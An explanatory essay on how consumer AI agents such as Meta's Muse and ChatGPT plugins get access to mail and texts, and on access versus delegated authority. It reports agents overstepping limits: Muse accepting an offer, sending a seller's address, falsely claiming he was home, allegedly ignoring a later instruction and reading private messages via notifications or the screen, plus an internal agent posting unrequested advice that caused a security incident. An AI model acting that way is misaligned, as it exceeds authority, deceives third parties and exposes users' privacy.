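# Permissions and confirmation for AI agents that act on a user's messages

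## How AI agents read and send a person's messages

An AI agent is an AI model that can operate other software and carry out a task in several steps for a user. It can search the user's mailbox, write a reply based on what it finds, send it and go on to the next one, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. During 2026, agents became ordinary consumer products, and people began to give them access to years of email and text messages.

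Human assistants have long handled other people's messages, relying on a mostly unspoken understanding of which to answer, which to leave alone, and when to ask first. The user of an AI agent has to put some of that understanding into settings and instructions, and the agent has to infer the rest, often from the messages themselves. It can infer wrongly while doing an ordinary task for its user, even when no attacker is involved.

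Three terms help describe such mistakes. *Access* is what the agent is technically able to read or do. A *permission* is a setting or rule for which actions the agent may take, must ask about, or may not take. *Delegated authority* is what the user has agreed to let the agent do in their name. When someone connects a mailbox so that an agent can find a flight booking, the same click may also let it write to everyone in the address book, which makes its access much wider than its delegated authority.

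### The products of 2026

The first of these agents to catch on was OpenClaw, a free, open-source program by Peter Steinberger that works through whichever messaging app the user prefers. On 30 January, it was two months old, on its third name, and had more than 114,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026). It took some skill to set up. Some people bought a separate computer to run it on, so that it could not damage their main one, but still connected it to their private email. The large companies followed in late summer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) date the Apple Messages plugin, an add-on that lets ChatGPT search and send texts from a Mac, to 20 August. Meta released Muse, a personal agent for phones and the web, on 8 September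 (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). According to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*, Meta modelled it on OpenClaw but aimed it at people with no technical experience, and made it free for most uses. OpenAI responded on 29 September with "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. Muse went to Meta's mass audience and topped the download charts in its first days, while OpenAI began with its high-end subscribers (Fried, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, 2026).

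### Connecting the account

Suppose a user tells one of these agents, "Sort out the replies I owe." The agent can act only if the user has connected an account, and what it can do then depends heavily on how that connection works.

An AI agent connects to a person's email through the mail provider. The company behind the agent asks the provider for one or more *scopes*, each a request to work with a particular kind of data or take a particular class of action. Google asks the user to approve the scopes when they install the app. Gmail's main scopes are as follows.

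| Gmail scope | Read mail | Write drafts | Send | Delete permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Headers and labels only | No | No | No |
| gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No | No |
| gmail.send | No | No | Yes | No |
| gmail.compose | Drafts only | Yes | Yes | No |
| gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full mailbox scope | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Google's *GmailScopes*, a reference page for programmers, describes Gmail's permissions, called scopes, briefly and fairly clearly. The full scope, for instance, allows an app to "read, compose, send, and permanently delete" all of a user's mail. None of the scopes in the table allows an app to write drafts without also allowing it to send. If a company promises that its agent will only draft replies in Gmail, it has to enforce that limit in its own software. By contrast, Nylas, a firm that sells email connections to software developers,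 lists separate Microsoft permissions for reading, sending and modifying mail, so an app can have permission to modify mail without permission to send it.

Google also ranks its scopes by sensitivity. Google's *Restricted Scopes* lists reading, drafting, modifying and full access as "restricted", which can require a developer to go through a security assessment. Even the scope that shows only headers and labels is restricted, but the scope that only allows sending is not. The classification seems meant to keep stored mail private, which is reasonable, but it offers much less protection against a bad message being sent under the user's name.

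Google advises developers to request the narrowest scope that a task needs. "Sort out the replies I owe" still needs a wide scope, because the agent has to read the mail to know what needs an answer, and it has to be able to send if the user wants the answers to go out. The agent's usefulness depends on how much access the user gives it, a tradeoff that the Associated Press states in the title of *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026).

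Text messages have no comparable menu. In *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, Fortune reporter Tatiana Sataua (2026) lists three Mac system settings that a user must switch on for OpenAI's plugin: AppleScript, which lets one program give commands to another; Accessibility, which lets a program operate the controls on the screen; and Full Disk Access, which opens protected files across the computer. OpenAI told Sataua that the plugin relies on these existing Mac features rather than on a connection Apple built for the purpose. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers an iMessage plugin that works similarly. It reads the Mac's message database file and sends replies through AppleScript. Full Disk Access covers far more than that file and can't be restricted to one conversation or to a period such as the past month, so any narrower limit has to come from the agent's own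 software.

That software adds its own settings on top of the provider's. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* distinguishes between connecting an account, the rights the provider has granted to that connection, and ChatGPT's own rules about when to ask the user first. Changing ChatGPT's rules does not disconnect the account. A user who tells ChatGPT to ask before every action changes its permissions but not its access.

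### From the message history to the context window

Once the account is connected, the user types a request. The model has not yet read the mailbox. A model works from its *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, which holds the user's request, the company's standing instructions and whatever the agent's tools have returned so far. Ten years of correspondence will often not fit, and even if it did, loading all of it for every request would be slow and expensive, so the agent searches the mailbox instead.

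An agent reads and sends messages with *tool calls*, which are single requests to other software, such as "search mail" or "send message". A search may look for particular words or for meaning. OpenAI's developer documentation describes how search by meaning works. Software first cuts documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its content, so passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. When the model submits a query, the software finds the chunks closest to it and returns their text for the model to use in its answer. This method needs an index prepared in advance. Sataua reports that, according to OpenAI, its Apple Messages plugin builds no index and reads messages only when a request calls for them.

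"Replies I owe" is hard to search for by either method. The agent has to translate the phrase into something software can look up, such as threads in which the other person wrote last, messages that contain a question, or messages the user never opened. Each of these searches returns some messages that need no answer and misses some that do. The phrase also sets no time limit, whereas one of the sample requests that MacRumors (2026) reproduces for the Messages plugin, "Suggest follow ups from yesterday in messages", does. A search for every unanswered question in the archive could well turn up something very strange, which is unlikely in a search of yesterday's messages.

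The tool returns a selection of messages to the model's context window, each with its sender and date if the tool supplies them. The model has only this selection, so it lacks anything that may have been settled by phone or in person. On a long task, the window can fill up, and the software may then shorten its earlier contents, sometimes including the user's instructions.

Many products have a second source of information about the user, *stored memory*. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT's memory holds details they have asked it to keep and can also draw on past chats if they allow it. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises an agent that acts on details a person mentioned only once, for example by remembering friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations. Unlike the message history, memory contains facts that a person or software has already selected and saved. Sataua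 notes that if a ChatGPT user stores a conversation in the cloud, text messages quoted in it may feed into the memories OpenAI keeps there. A detail from an old text can then appear in a later task without the rest of the message.

### From a proposed action to a sent message

After reading the selected messages, the model writes its replies and produces another tool call for each one. Each call is essentially a short form containing the tool (send message), the recipient, and the text. Producing the call does not send the message. Separate, ordinary software receives the call and either carries it out, refuses it, or holds it until the user approves it.

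The last arrangement is an *approval gate*, and its request to the user is a *confirmation*. ChatGPT may show the confirmation as a card that describes the app and the proposed action before anything runs. OpenAI's default for the Apple Messages plugin is to ask the user to approve both the message and its recipients. Muse also has a second agent, the Sentinel, which runs on the same cloud computer but separately from Muse. According to Meta, nothing that Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval, and the Sentinel asks the user when it needs permission. A model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place, as the Sentinel does, is an *automatic reviewer*.

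A confirmation gate sits outside the model, so it works even if the model fails to follow an instruction such as "ask me before you send anything", which is in the context window with all the other text. The person or reviewer who looks at the confirmation card still has to judge whether the message is a good idea, because the gate cannot check that.

Once the action is allowed, the software uses the connection the user set up earlier to pass the message to Gmail or the Messages app, which delivers it like any other. The *correspondent*, the person at the other end, gets a message from the user's own address or number. The tool then returns a result, such as "sent", which is added to the context window, and the model goes on to the next reply. This loop of call, result and next call makes the system an agent, and it can repeat many times after one sentence from the user.

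An agent can keep running while its user is away. Muse continues working after the user closes the app and checks back when it needs approval. Since 25 August, ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to set up tasks that start automatically when a new Gmail message arrives, though actions that require approval wait for the user's review. A request such as "Sort out the replies I owe" can therefore become a standing instruction, which the agent may act on while the user is asleep.

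### A two-year-old text

The search returns a two-year-old message from a friend: "Send me your new address when you move." The user has since moved. A delivery notice in the mailbox gives the new address, and nothing in the thread suggests that the user wrote back. Taken literally, the message means the user owes the friend a reply. The agent can write two friendly lines with the address and send them, but it is unclear whether it should.

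There is a fair case that the agent should send the address. The user asked for this kind of housekeeping, the friend asked for the address, and the friend's condition has been met. Some users would be delighted. But the text of the message would be the same if the friend had already got the address a year ago, from a phone call or a visit, or had wanted it for an invitation to a wedding that is now over. It would also be the same if the two had fallen out and the user had chosen not to reply, or if the number now belonged to a stranger, who would learn where the user lives.

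The agent has all the access it needs to send this message. Its permissions may not determine whether it should, because a setting that allows it to send messages applies to this one as much as to a reply about tomorrow's lunch. The agent therefore has to consider what authority the user has delegated, and it has only one vague sentence to judge from. "Sort out" could mean send the replies, draft them, or just make a list.

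If a message is unclear, asking the user would clear it up in a few seconds. But the same search may have turned up forty such messages, and answering forty questions could take the user as much effort as writing many of the replies.

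## What a user authorises by handing over an account

Whether the agent should text the new address to the old friend depends on what the user has agreed to, and no account setting records that. Veronica Rivera, who works on cybersecurity and privacy at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that using an AI agent is like "handing someone your keys and a to-do list". The keys give the agent access, and the list is as close as most users come to stating what the agent may do with it. A neighbour with a key and a note saying "water the plants" can open every drawer in the house, but nobody would read the note as permission to do so.

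### Access, permission and authority

An agent's access to an account, its authority to do a task, and its permissions in the software are separate, and any of the three can exist without the others. Suppose a user wants an agent to email the landlord about a broken boiler. If the user asks for this before connecting a mailbox, the agent has authority but no access. If the user disconnected the mailbox last month but left the app set to send without asking, the agent has permission but no access. If the mailbox connection allows sending but the app's own settings block it, the agent has access and authority but no permission, so it can't send the email.

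Now suppose the user has enabled every permission. The agent writes to the landlord about the boiler, finds an offer in the same thread to end the lease early, and accepts it. The connection and the settings allowed both emails, since they went from the same account to the same person, but the agent had no authority to end the lease. This is *overreach*, an action that goes beyond the delegated authority even though no outsider has tampered with the agent.

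A company can look up which scopes a user granted and which button they pressed, but how much authority the user delegated is a matter of judgement. It depends on what the user said, what the task was for and what the agent could fairly conclude, and two honest people may disagree about it. Some complaints are only about access. For example, a columnist reported that Muse read notifications of private texts without being granted access, which Meta disputes. The best-documented complaint about Muse, however, is mostly about authority.

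### The keyboard sale

On 26 September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a used Logitech keyboard he had listed on Facebook Marketplace for 15 Canadian dollars. He gave Muse his address for pickup, the pickup times and the payment options, and told it to keep its conversations with buyers "short, casual, and human". Muse also needed his permission to manage the listing, and Robb chose "Allow Always" instead of "Allow One Time". The fullest account is on Markus Brinsa's blog, Chatbots Behaving Badly.

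A buyer named Usman offered $10, and Muse accepted. In the screenshots described in CSDN's *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！*, an article from a Chinese site for programmers, the seller's side insisted on pickup and the two sides agreed on a time between 8 and 10 that evening. Muse also sent the building's address. Usman drove for half an hour with his wife and daughter, arrived at about 9:15 and sent a photo of the door. At 9:27 he got the reply "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was out and did not know anyone was coming. Usman left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

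### Which of these acts the grant covered

Robb clearly authorised Muse to answer buyers. He said he took "Allow Always" to mean that Muse could reply to Marketplace messages without asking him each time.

Accepting the $10 is harder to judge. Robb expected Muse to bring him any offer first, but he seems to have told it so only afterwards. He had brought Muse in to spare himself the bargaining, people on Marketplace haggle all the time, and the discount was five dollars. But accepting an offer commits the seller, unlike answering a question about the keys. The grant was ambiguous about whether Muse could accept offers, and the permission could not resolve this, because "Yes, it's still available" and "OK, $10 works" are both messages sent through the same kind of tool call. Meta said at Muse's launch that users could limit permissions to a task, a service, a transaction or a period of time,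 according to Axios. Such limits would not easily have separated these two messages, which belonged to the same task and transaction on the same service.

There was no such ambiguity with another item Robb was selling. He had set a minimum price, and Muse seemingly suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less. Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press without further comment.

Muse had a better case for disclosing the address than the headlines suggest. Robb had supplied pickup times and a pickup address, which is only useful for telling a buyer where to go. A human helper with the same information could fairly have concluded that arranging a pickup was part of the job. But only a buyer with an agreed sale needs the address, so if Muse had no authority to accept Usman's offer, it had no authority to send him there either. Either way, Muse should have told Robb that a stranger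 was on the way, if only because somebody had to be home to hand over the keyboard. With an hour's notice, Robb could have gone home or cancelled the pickup.

When Robb asked why it had shared the address, Muse wrote that it had taken the pickup location and his approval of automatic replies, together, as permission to include the address in its replies. It added, "I never asked you for consent to do so." A model writes such an explanation after the fact, and it may not describe what produced the behaviour, though this one fits the order of events. If it is right, Muse combined two fairly harmless grants into permission for a disclosure that Robb had never considered.

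Nothing Robb granted could be read as authorising Muse to send "Yep, I'm here!" The statement was false, and his request for messages that sounded human was about tone. The message also kept a family outside for another eleven minutes. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* that Muse later called the message "my auto-reply" and took the blame for it.

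At 10:27 that night, Usman received an apology from Robb's account, saying that something had come up and offering him another day. CSDN says Robb wrote it himself, but according to Constantin, Muse told Robb that it had sent the buyer an apology. If Muse wrote this message, it made up an excuse for Robb and reopened a sale he had never agreed to.

### Robb's later instructions and Meta's response

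Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him, and Muse apologised. Later, according to Chatbots Behaving Badly, he ordered it not to give out his address any more, but when friends helped him test this, Muse sent the address anyway. The evidence is fairly thin, since it is a short blog summary based on Robb's own account. If it is accurate, this was a clearer case of overreach than the original disclosure. One could argue about what a pickup address implied before the instruction, but Robb had now withdrawn his consent in plain words, even though Muse still had the address and could still send it.

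David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, replied publicly that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He wrote that in similar reports Meta had consistently found that "Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb disputed this, saying Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer had arrived. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that Singleton had described other cases without explaining Robb's, but also cautioned that Robb's screenshots alone could not show that Muse had exceeded a permission.

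That caution was reasonable at the time. By October, Robb had traced the disclosure to the "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, and had said the prompt was easy to overlook. He and Singleton could both be right, because Muse may have asked for permission correctly, once, at the start, without Robb ever authorising the sale to Usman.

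According to Techlicious, Meta also says that users get a notification before Muse does anything sensitive. Robb says he got none before the buyer arrived. Perhaps Meta's software did not classify a stranger's visit to his home as sensitive, or perhaps it had already counted "Allow Always" as his approval. The second would be worse, because a user who wanted to stop approving routine replies would also have given up warnings about sensitive actions.

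### An answer on Meta's internal forum

Earlier in 2026, a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there, although the engineer had not told it to. The colleague followed the advice, and for nearly two hours employees without authorisation could reach systems that held sensitive company and user data. Meta classed the incident as "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level, and said that nobody had misused user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, which summarises reporting by The Information. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* adds that, according to Meta's internal report, other unspecified issues also contributed.

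Authority is easier to judge here than in the keyboard sale. Muse's job there was to talk to strangers, and the argument is about how far that job went. Here the engineer asked for an analysis, and the agent had finished that task once the engineer could read it. In the agent's favour, people usually analyse a colleague's question in order to answer it, so the post probably served the purpose behind the request. But it also meant the engineer couldn't check the advice before anyone used it. A junior colleague who did the same would probably get a talking-to, even if the answer was correct.

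### Authority in the law of agency

Courts have long decided cases about human assistants who exceeded their authority. In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006, summarises the main rules from the case law. It is not a statute, but American judges often consult it.

Under Section 2.01, an agent has *actual authority* if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to act that way, and that belief accords with the principal's "manifestations" to it, meaning words or conduct. An expectation the principal kept private limits the agent only if the agent knew of it or should have worked it out. Because the test applies when the agent acts, authority can lapse while a permission stays switched on in a settings menu.

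Lawyers call actual authority *express* when the principal has spelled it out and *implied* when it follows from the job. Under Section 2.02, actual authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. If the agent knows what the principal meant by an instruction, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty. According to the official comments, if an act would have serious consequences for the principal, that can be a reason to doubt that the principal authorised it.

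A human assistant with the same instructions could probably have defended accepting $10, since Robb had not asked to see each offer and little money was at stake. Sending a stranger to his home at night without telling him would have been much harder to defend, because a loyal assistant would have phoned him. And nobody could reasonably believe that Robb wanted to tell a buyer he was at home when he was not.

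Section 2.03 covers *apparent authority*, under which someone can bind a principal without actual authority if the third party reasonably believes the authority exists and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations". Suppose a company gives an employee the title of purchasing manager but privately forbids orders above $5,000. A supplier who doesn't know about the limit can generally hold the company to an ordinary order for $8,000. The company may have a claim against the manager, but that doesn't affect the supplier.

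Usman was in a similar position to the supplier. He had seen Robb's listing and received first-person messages from Robb's account, and he could not have known of any limit on what Muse was supposed to do. The rule does not fit his case exactly, because he thought he was dealing with Robb himself. The reason behind it still applies, since Robb had put Muse in a position to write as him. An AI agent can therefore exceed its authority and still leave its user answerable for the result.

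### Why software is not a legal agent

None of these rules applies directly to Muse. Section 1.01 of the Restatement describes agency as a relationship between persons in which both parties consent and the agent takes on a duty of loyalty. A program is not a legal person and cannot consent or owe a duty. The comments to section 1.04 describe computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so Muse is legally a tool of its user.

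US law on electronic transactions starts from the same idea, though its vocabulary is confusing. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, calls a program that acts without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent". Under section 14, such programs can form contracts with individuals, and with each other even if no individual knew of or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

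In the United States, a user in Robb's position could not escape a sale just by showing that he never saw the messages. He could still dispute whether Muse's acts were attributable to him, but he would have fewer grounds under the statutes than under agency law. The statutes were written with simpler programs in mind, such as one that reorders stock when supplies run low. The owner of such a program chose the rule it follows, so it is easy to treat the order as the owner's act. Robb chose neither the price nor the words, but under the comments to the model law, a program is still a tool and its user is generally responsible for the results. The act also lets individuals undo certain mistakes they make while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. This could help a buyer who mistyped an offer to Muse, but not a seller whose own agent made the mistake.

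Robb lives in Ontario, where the Electronic Commerce Act of 2000 also recognises contracts formed through electronic agents. In the best-known Canadian decision on a chatbot's mistakes, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. But Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own website to advise customers. An individual who tries out Meta's product for a day has much less control over how it behaves, and it would be harsh to hold that person to the same standard.

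### Where the comparison with a human assistant fails

Agency law separates authorised acts from unauthorised ones, and it also gives human agents a reason to be careful. Those who exceed their authority may have to compensate the principal or the third party, and may well lose their jobs. None of these penalties applied to Muse. Robb got the bad rating and Usman lost an evening. Meta could improve the product, but it was not a party to the sale.

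Another difference is who words the grant. Someone who hires an assistant usually chooses how to describe the job. Robb wrote some instructions, but the most important thing he communicated was his choice of "Allow Always", a phrase that Meta wrote and its software interpreted. The prompt gave him no way to let Muse answer questions while he handled offers himself. He could have typed that as an instruction, but only if he had foreseen the problem.

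Human assistants also commonly say who they are. A message beginning "I'm helping Matt with his listings" would have let Usman ask whether Matt knew he was coming. A label gives readers a reason to check, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. The agent's post on Meta's forum was labelled as AI-generated, and the colleague followed its advice anyway.

Finally, a human assistant who misreads instructions causes trouble for one employer, but a model that tends to assume it can share pickup addresses may give out those of many people who use it to sell things. An error that is tolerable in one assistant can therefore be serious in a widely used product.

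### How far implied authority should reach

Most delegated work depends on implied authority, because nobody lists every step of a job in advance. If Muse could do only what Robb had spelled out, it would have had to ask him whether to say that the keyboard was available, whether all the keys worked and whether it came with a cable. Robb would have had less trouble making the $15 sale himself. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action can start approving by reflex. Reading an agent's authority narrowly may even push users to choose "Allow Always", the broadest permission on offer, to stop the questions.

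Reading the user's permission broadly is a problem because the agent itself decides what the permission covers. Muse both carried out the sale and decided how far it extended, and almost any step that moves a sale along can look incidental to selling. Even "Yep, I'm here!" can look that way, because it kept the buyer at the door. Human agents also interpret their own instructions, but they know a court may later compare their interpretation with a reasonable person's. Often, nothing outside an AI agent checks its interpretation before the message goes out. Muse does have an automatic reviewer, the Sentinel, but if it worked as Meta describes, it approved every one of these messages.

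It makes more sense for an agent to interpret its authority according to the act than to apply one interpretation to the whole job. An agent selling a keyboard can interpret its authority generously when it answers routine questions, but it should interpret it strictly before it commits the user to a deal or gives out a home address. It should never invent the user's whereabouts. Under this approach, Muse could have chatted with Usman all evening, but it would have had to ask Robb about the $10 offer, which he could have answered in a few seconds.

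Sood suggests letting the agent negotiate within a price range the user has already set, which would take even less of the user's time. An express limit would then replace a guess about implied authority. This works only if the agent keeps to the range, and the $100 error occurred on Robb's other listing even though that listing already had a minimum price.

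## Reading private message histories

Matt Robb complained about messages that Muse sent, but an agent can also overreach just by reading messages. A user who connects a mailbox so that the agent can find a washing machine receipt has hardly agreed to let it look through ten years of letters from a former partner.

### Why reading needs its own permission

Some products already separate permission to read messages from permission to send them. Meta told Fast Company Middle East that people who connect their email to Muse can limit it to reading or let it send as well. Read-only access prevents embarrassing replies, but the agent can still read something it should have left alone. An apology can't undo that, and the user usually has no way to discover it, whereas a bad message appears in the sent folder or the recipient will mention it.

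Read-only access to a mailbox also doesn't stop an agent from sharing what it reads through another channel. Suppose an agent may only read the user's email but may send texts. It could learn from a solicitor's email that the user is getting divorced, and mention this in a text answering the landlord's question about renewing the lease. The agent would have stayed within both permissions. Muse may have combined two permissions similarly in the Marketplace sale, when it put Robb's pickup address in its automatic replies.

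### What "read my messages" covers

The phrase "reading private message histories" sets no limit on how far back the agent may go, which conversations it may open or whose words it may read. In The Jerusalem Post's *When your AI reads someone else's messages too*, the opinion writer Esti Peshin imagines an executive who gives an AI assistant fifteen threads from colleagues, a board member, his lawyer, his children's school and a friend. To draft some of the replies, the assistant uses a conversation from three months earlier. People have long shared screenshots of texts, as Peshin acknowledges, but they chose each message they shared. An agent with the full history can "reach back through a relationship's entire written record" whenever the user asks.

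Messages that are harmless one at a time, such as a text about a missed dinner, can reveal a lot together. Anyone who can search eight years of texts between two sisters for the word "drinking" may be able to piece together a medical history that neither of them ever wrote down. Someone other than the user wrote about half the words in such a thread, meaning them only for the user, and some of the words concern a third person who was never in the conversation.

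Users often give software more access than a task needs because that is the quickest way to get it working. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025), a guide to privacy settings on the Mac, says the simplest fix for an app that has trouble reaching a protected folder is usually to give it Full Disk Access. It warns that this can leave many apps with access they don't need, and recommends checking from time to time which apps have it.

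### The Muse iMessage case

In September 2026 Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., was discussing the new iPhones with his podcast co-host, Stephen Robles. Moments later, Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research. It also flagged a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* quotes Aten as saying that he had not asked for any of this, had never given Muse permission to read his messages, and remembered explicitly choosing not to.

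Muse's first explanation was that it had read Aten's notifications. Manton Reece, the developer of the blogging service Micro.blog, thought Muse had clearly made this up (Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*). TechRadar called it a lie, which probably goes too far, since a model's account of its own behaviour may be wrong without being a lie. Either way, Aten could not find out from the agent what it had read.

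Meta denied that Muse had read the messages without Aten's consent. Reece partly tested this on his own computer. He added code to his Mac app, which like Muse runs outside Apple's sandbox (a set of restrictions that confines an app largely to its own files), and tried to open the Messages app's history database. The system blocked him because his app did not have Full Disk Access. He then tried to reach the file through Terminal, another program that might already have that access, and the Mac displayed a further prompt, which he believed Aten would have noticed. Reece was fairly confident that Muse does not read the Messages database without permission, but he added that it was hard to work out afterwards what had gone wrong.

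It is also unclear how much Muse read. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) alleges that Muse took messages "past and present" and uploaded them to Meta's cloud. Aten's two examples both concerned events that week, so Muse could have seen only a few recent messages or copied the whole archive.

### What Reuters found inside Meta

In November, Reuters described how an AI agent could read messages through push notifications, without opening any database. The article, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), drew on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. One employee had received a reminder on her phone to answer her sister on Signal, which uses end-to-end encryption so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. She wrote that she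 "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague replied that Muse had permission to read push notifications by default on Android phones.

Reuters then reproduced the access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. When testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone, it took the text from the notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility controls for people with disabilities. Both times, it bypassed the "Connector", Meta's tool for linking apps, and relied on permissions from the initial setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone, according to Constantin's *An extreme privacy violation* (2026). Signal's encryption didn't prevent the access because Signal has to decrypt a message before the user can read it.

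Meta said that users had allowed all this. According to a spokesperson, users must opt in to notification access, which is a general Android option, and on a Mac they must allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm on a settings screen (Ma, 2026, in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*). This account is hard to reconcile with that of the employee who found the permission on by default, although Meta also said that its staff use different versions of Muse from the public.

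Even if every user opted in, what they thought they were allowing still matters. Notification access can expose messages from every app that shows them in its alerts. Someone who grants it so that an assistant can mention parcels and meetings may well not realise that the assistant can also read texts from their sister. The opt-in is good evidence that the user permitted access to notifications, but weaker evidence that they agreed to have their Signal messages read.

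The Mac tests may also explain what happened to Aten. If he allowed accessibility and screen recording during setup but declined the connection to Messages, Muse could have read the conversation off his screen, and both he and Meta would be right about what he had agreed to. This is a guess. Reece's tests neither support it nor rule it out, because he looked only at the database.

Other posts described chats that seemed meant for someone else. Muse messaged employees about a childcare request they had not made, career advice they had not sought and orders they had not placed. One man was getting weather and tide information for fishing when Muse added the balances of a Capital One and a Charles Schwab account. He had never discussed banking with it and feared the figures were someone else's. Another employee reported that Muse had offered to message someone selling a coffee table, in a chat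 that was "not my conversation".

Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents". He said many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, meaning the model had made them up, and that Meta had already addressed them. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team had told colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that it appeared to invent messages in response, often about the most uncomfortable subjects, such as money and security.

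This explanation is plausible. Meta runs each user's agent on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud, which should keep accounts separate. A model can also make up a bank balance to the cent as easily as a round number. But Reuters could not establish whether Muse had invented the information or taken it from other users. Ma goes further than Reuters in writing that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", and the only explanation in either article comes from Meta. The fisherman had no way to check, but Meta could at least look for another user whose agent had handled those two balances.

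### Contextual integrity

If the coffee table chat did come from another account, few people would dispute that it was a breach of privacy. It is harder to say what is wrong when an agent reads messages that its own user could open at any time. *Contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, helps here. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. When a patient tells a doctor about a bad back, the doctor may pass this on to a specialist. Telling the patient's employer would violate the patient's privacy, even if the patient never asked the doctor to keep it quiet.

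Nissenbaum describes each flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms of transmission, such as "in confidence" or "because the law requires it". A change in any of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

Suppose Ana texts her brother, "Hospital tests on the 14th. Haven't told Mum." A week later, he asks his agent to find a date for a family lunch. The agent searches his messages and writes to their mother, "The 14th won't work because Ana has her hospital tests."

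| Parameter | Ana's text | The agent's message |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ana | The agent, writing as her brother |
| Recipient | Her brother | Their mother |
| Subject | Ana | Ana |
| Type of information | Health, and a date | Health, and a date |
| Terms of transmission | In confidence | As a reason to avoid a date |

The subject and the type of information are the same in both columns, so a filter that looked only for medical details could not distinguish this message from an acceptable one. If the agent had texted Ana on the 14th to wish her luck, it would have used the same fact from the same thread, under the same permissions. The lunch message is wrong because of who received it and on what terms. "The 14th doesn't work, how about the 21st?" would have been enough.

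Ana's "haven't told Mum" gave the agent a clue, but most people wouldn't write that because they assume their brother knows. The agent then has to infer the family's norms from whatever texts its search returned, which may not include the ones that matter.

The same analysis applies earlier, when the agent reads Ana's text. A spelling checker also processes private messages, but people don't think of it as a recipient. The company behind an agent looks more like a recipient if it keeps or learns from what the agent reads. Meta trains its models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users*. The fact-checking site PolitiFact has reported that Meta does not train its AI on private messages in Instagram, WhatsApp or Messenger. If interactions with Muse include the texts it retrieves, a friend's message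 could have weaker protection because someone else connected an agent.

One objection to contextual integrity is that it favours whatever people already do, and there are few settled norms for AI agents. Nissenbaum replies that breaking an established norm counts against a new practice but doesn't rule it out, because the new practice may serve the purposes of the setting better than the old one. An agent that reminds Ana's brother to ring her after the tests arguably meets that standard. Using her text to improve a commercial product would be much harder to defend, because it does nothing for her or for the family.

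### The correspondents' case

In this example, Ana has more to lose than her brother, and she had no part in the decision to let an agent read her texts. Peshin objects that one participant in a conversation makes this decision for everyone else. OpenAI's Messages plugin requires the user's explicit consent, but the other people in the user's threads have no way of knowing that it exists. Years of their private conversations can become searchable even if they have never used ChatGPT or accepted its terms.

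Defenders of the plugin reply that people have long let assistants read their mail. Secretaries opened the boss's letters, and a driver may ask a passenger to read out a text. Anyone who sends a message accepts that the recipient may show it to someone. Defenders also say the plugin differs from spyware because it is off by default. And if every correspondent had to agree first, a single unresponsive contact could prevent a user from having an agent search their own mailbox.

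The reply is right that correspondents should not have a veto, but it does not justify unlimited reading, because human assistants did not have that either. A secretary usually left letters marked "personal" unopened, handled that day's post rather than every letter the boss had ever received, and forgot most of it. An agent that can search a whole archive has none of these limits unless somebody builds them in. Correspondents' interests can count even if nobody asks for their consent, much as a considerate person thinks twice before forwarding a friend's text.

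WhatsApp's "Advanced chat privacy" setting, which is turned on for one chat at a time, blocks message export and disables AI tools in that chat, according to Particle.news' *WhatsApp Refutes Viral Claim on Meta AI Reading Chats*. It probably would not stop an agent that reads the screen or notifications, which is how Muse got at Signal messages.

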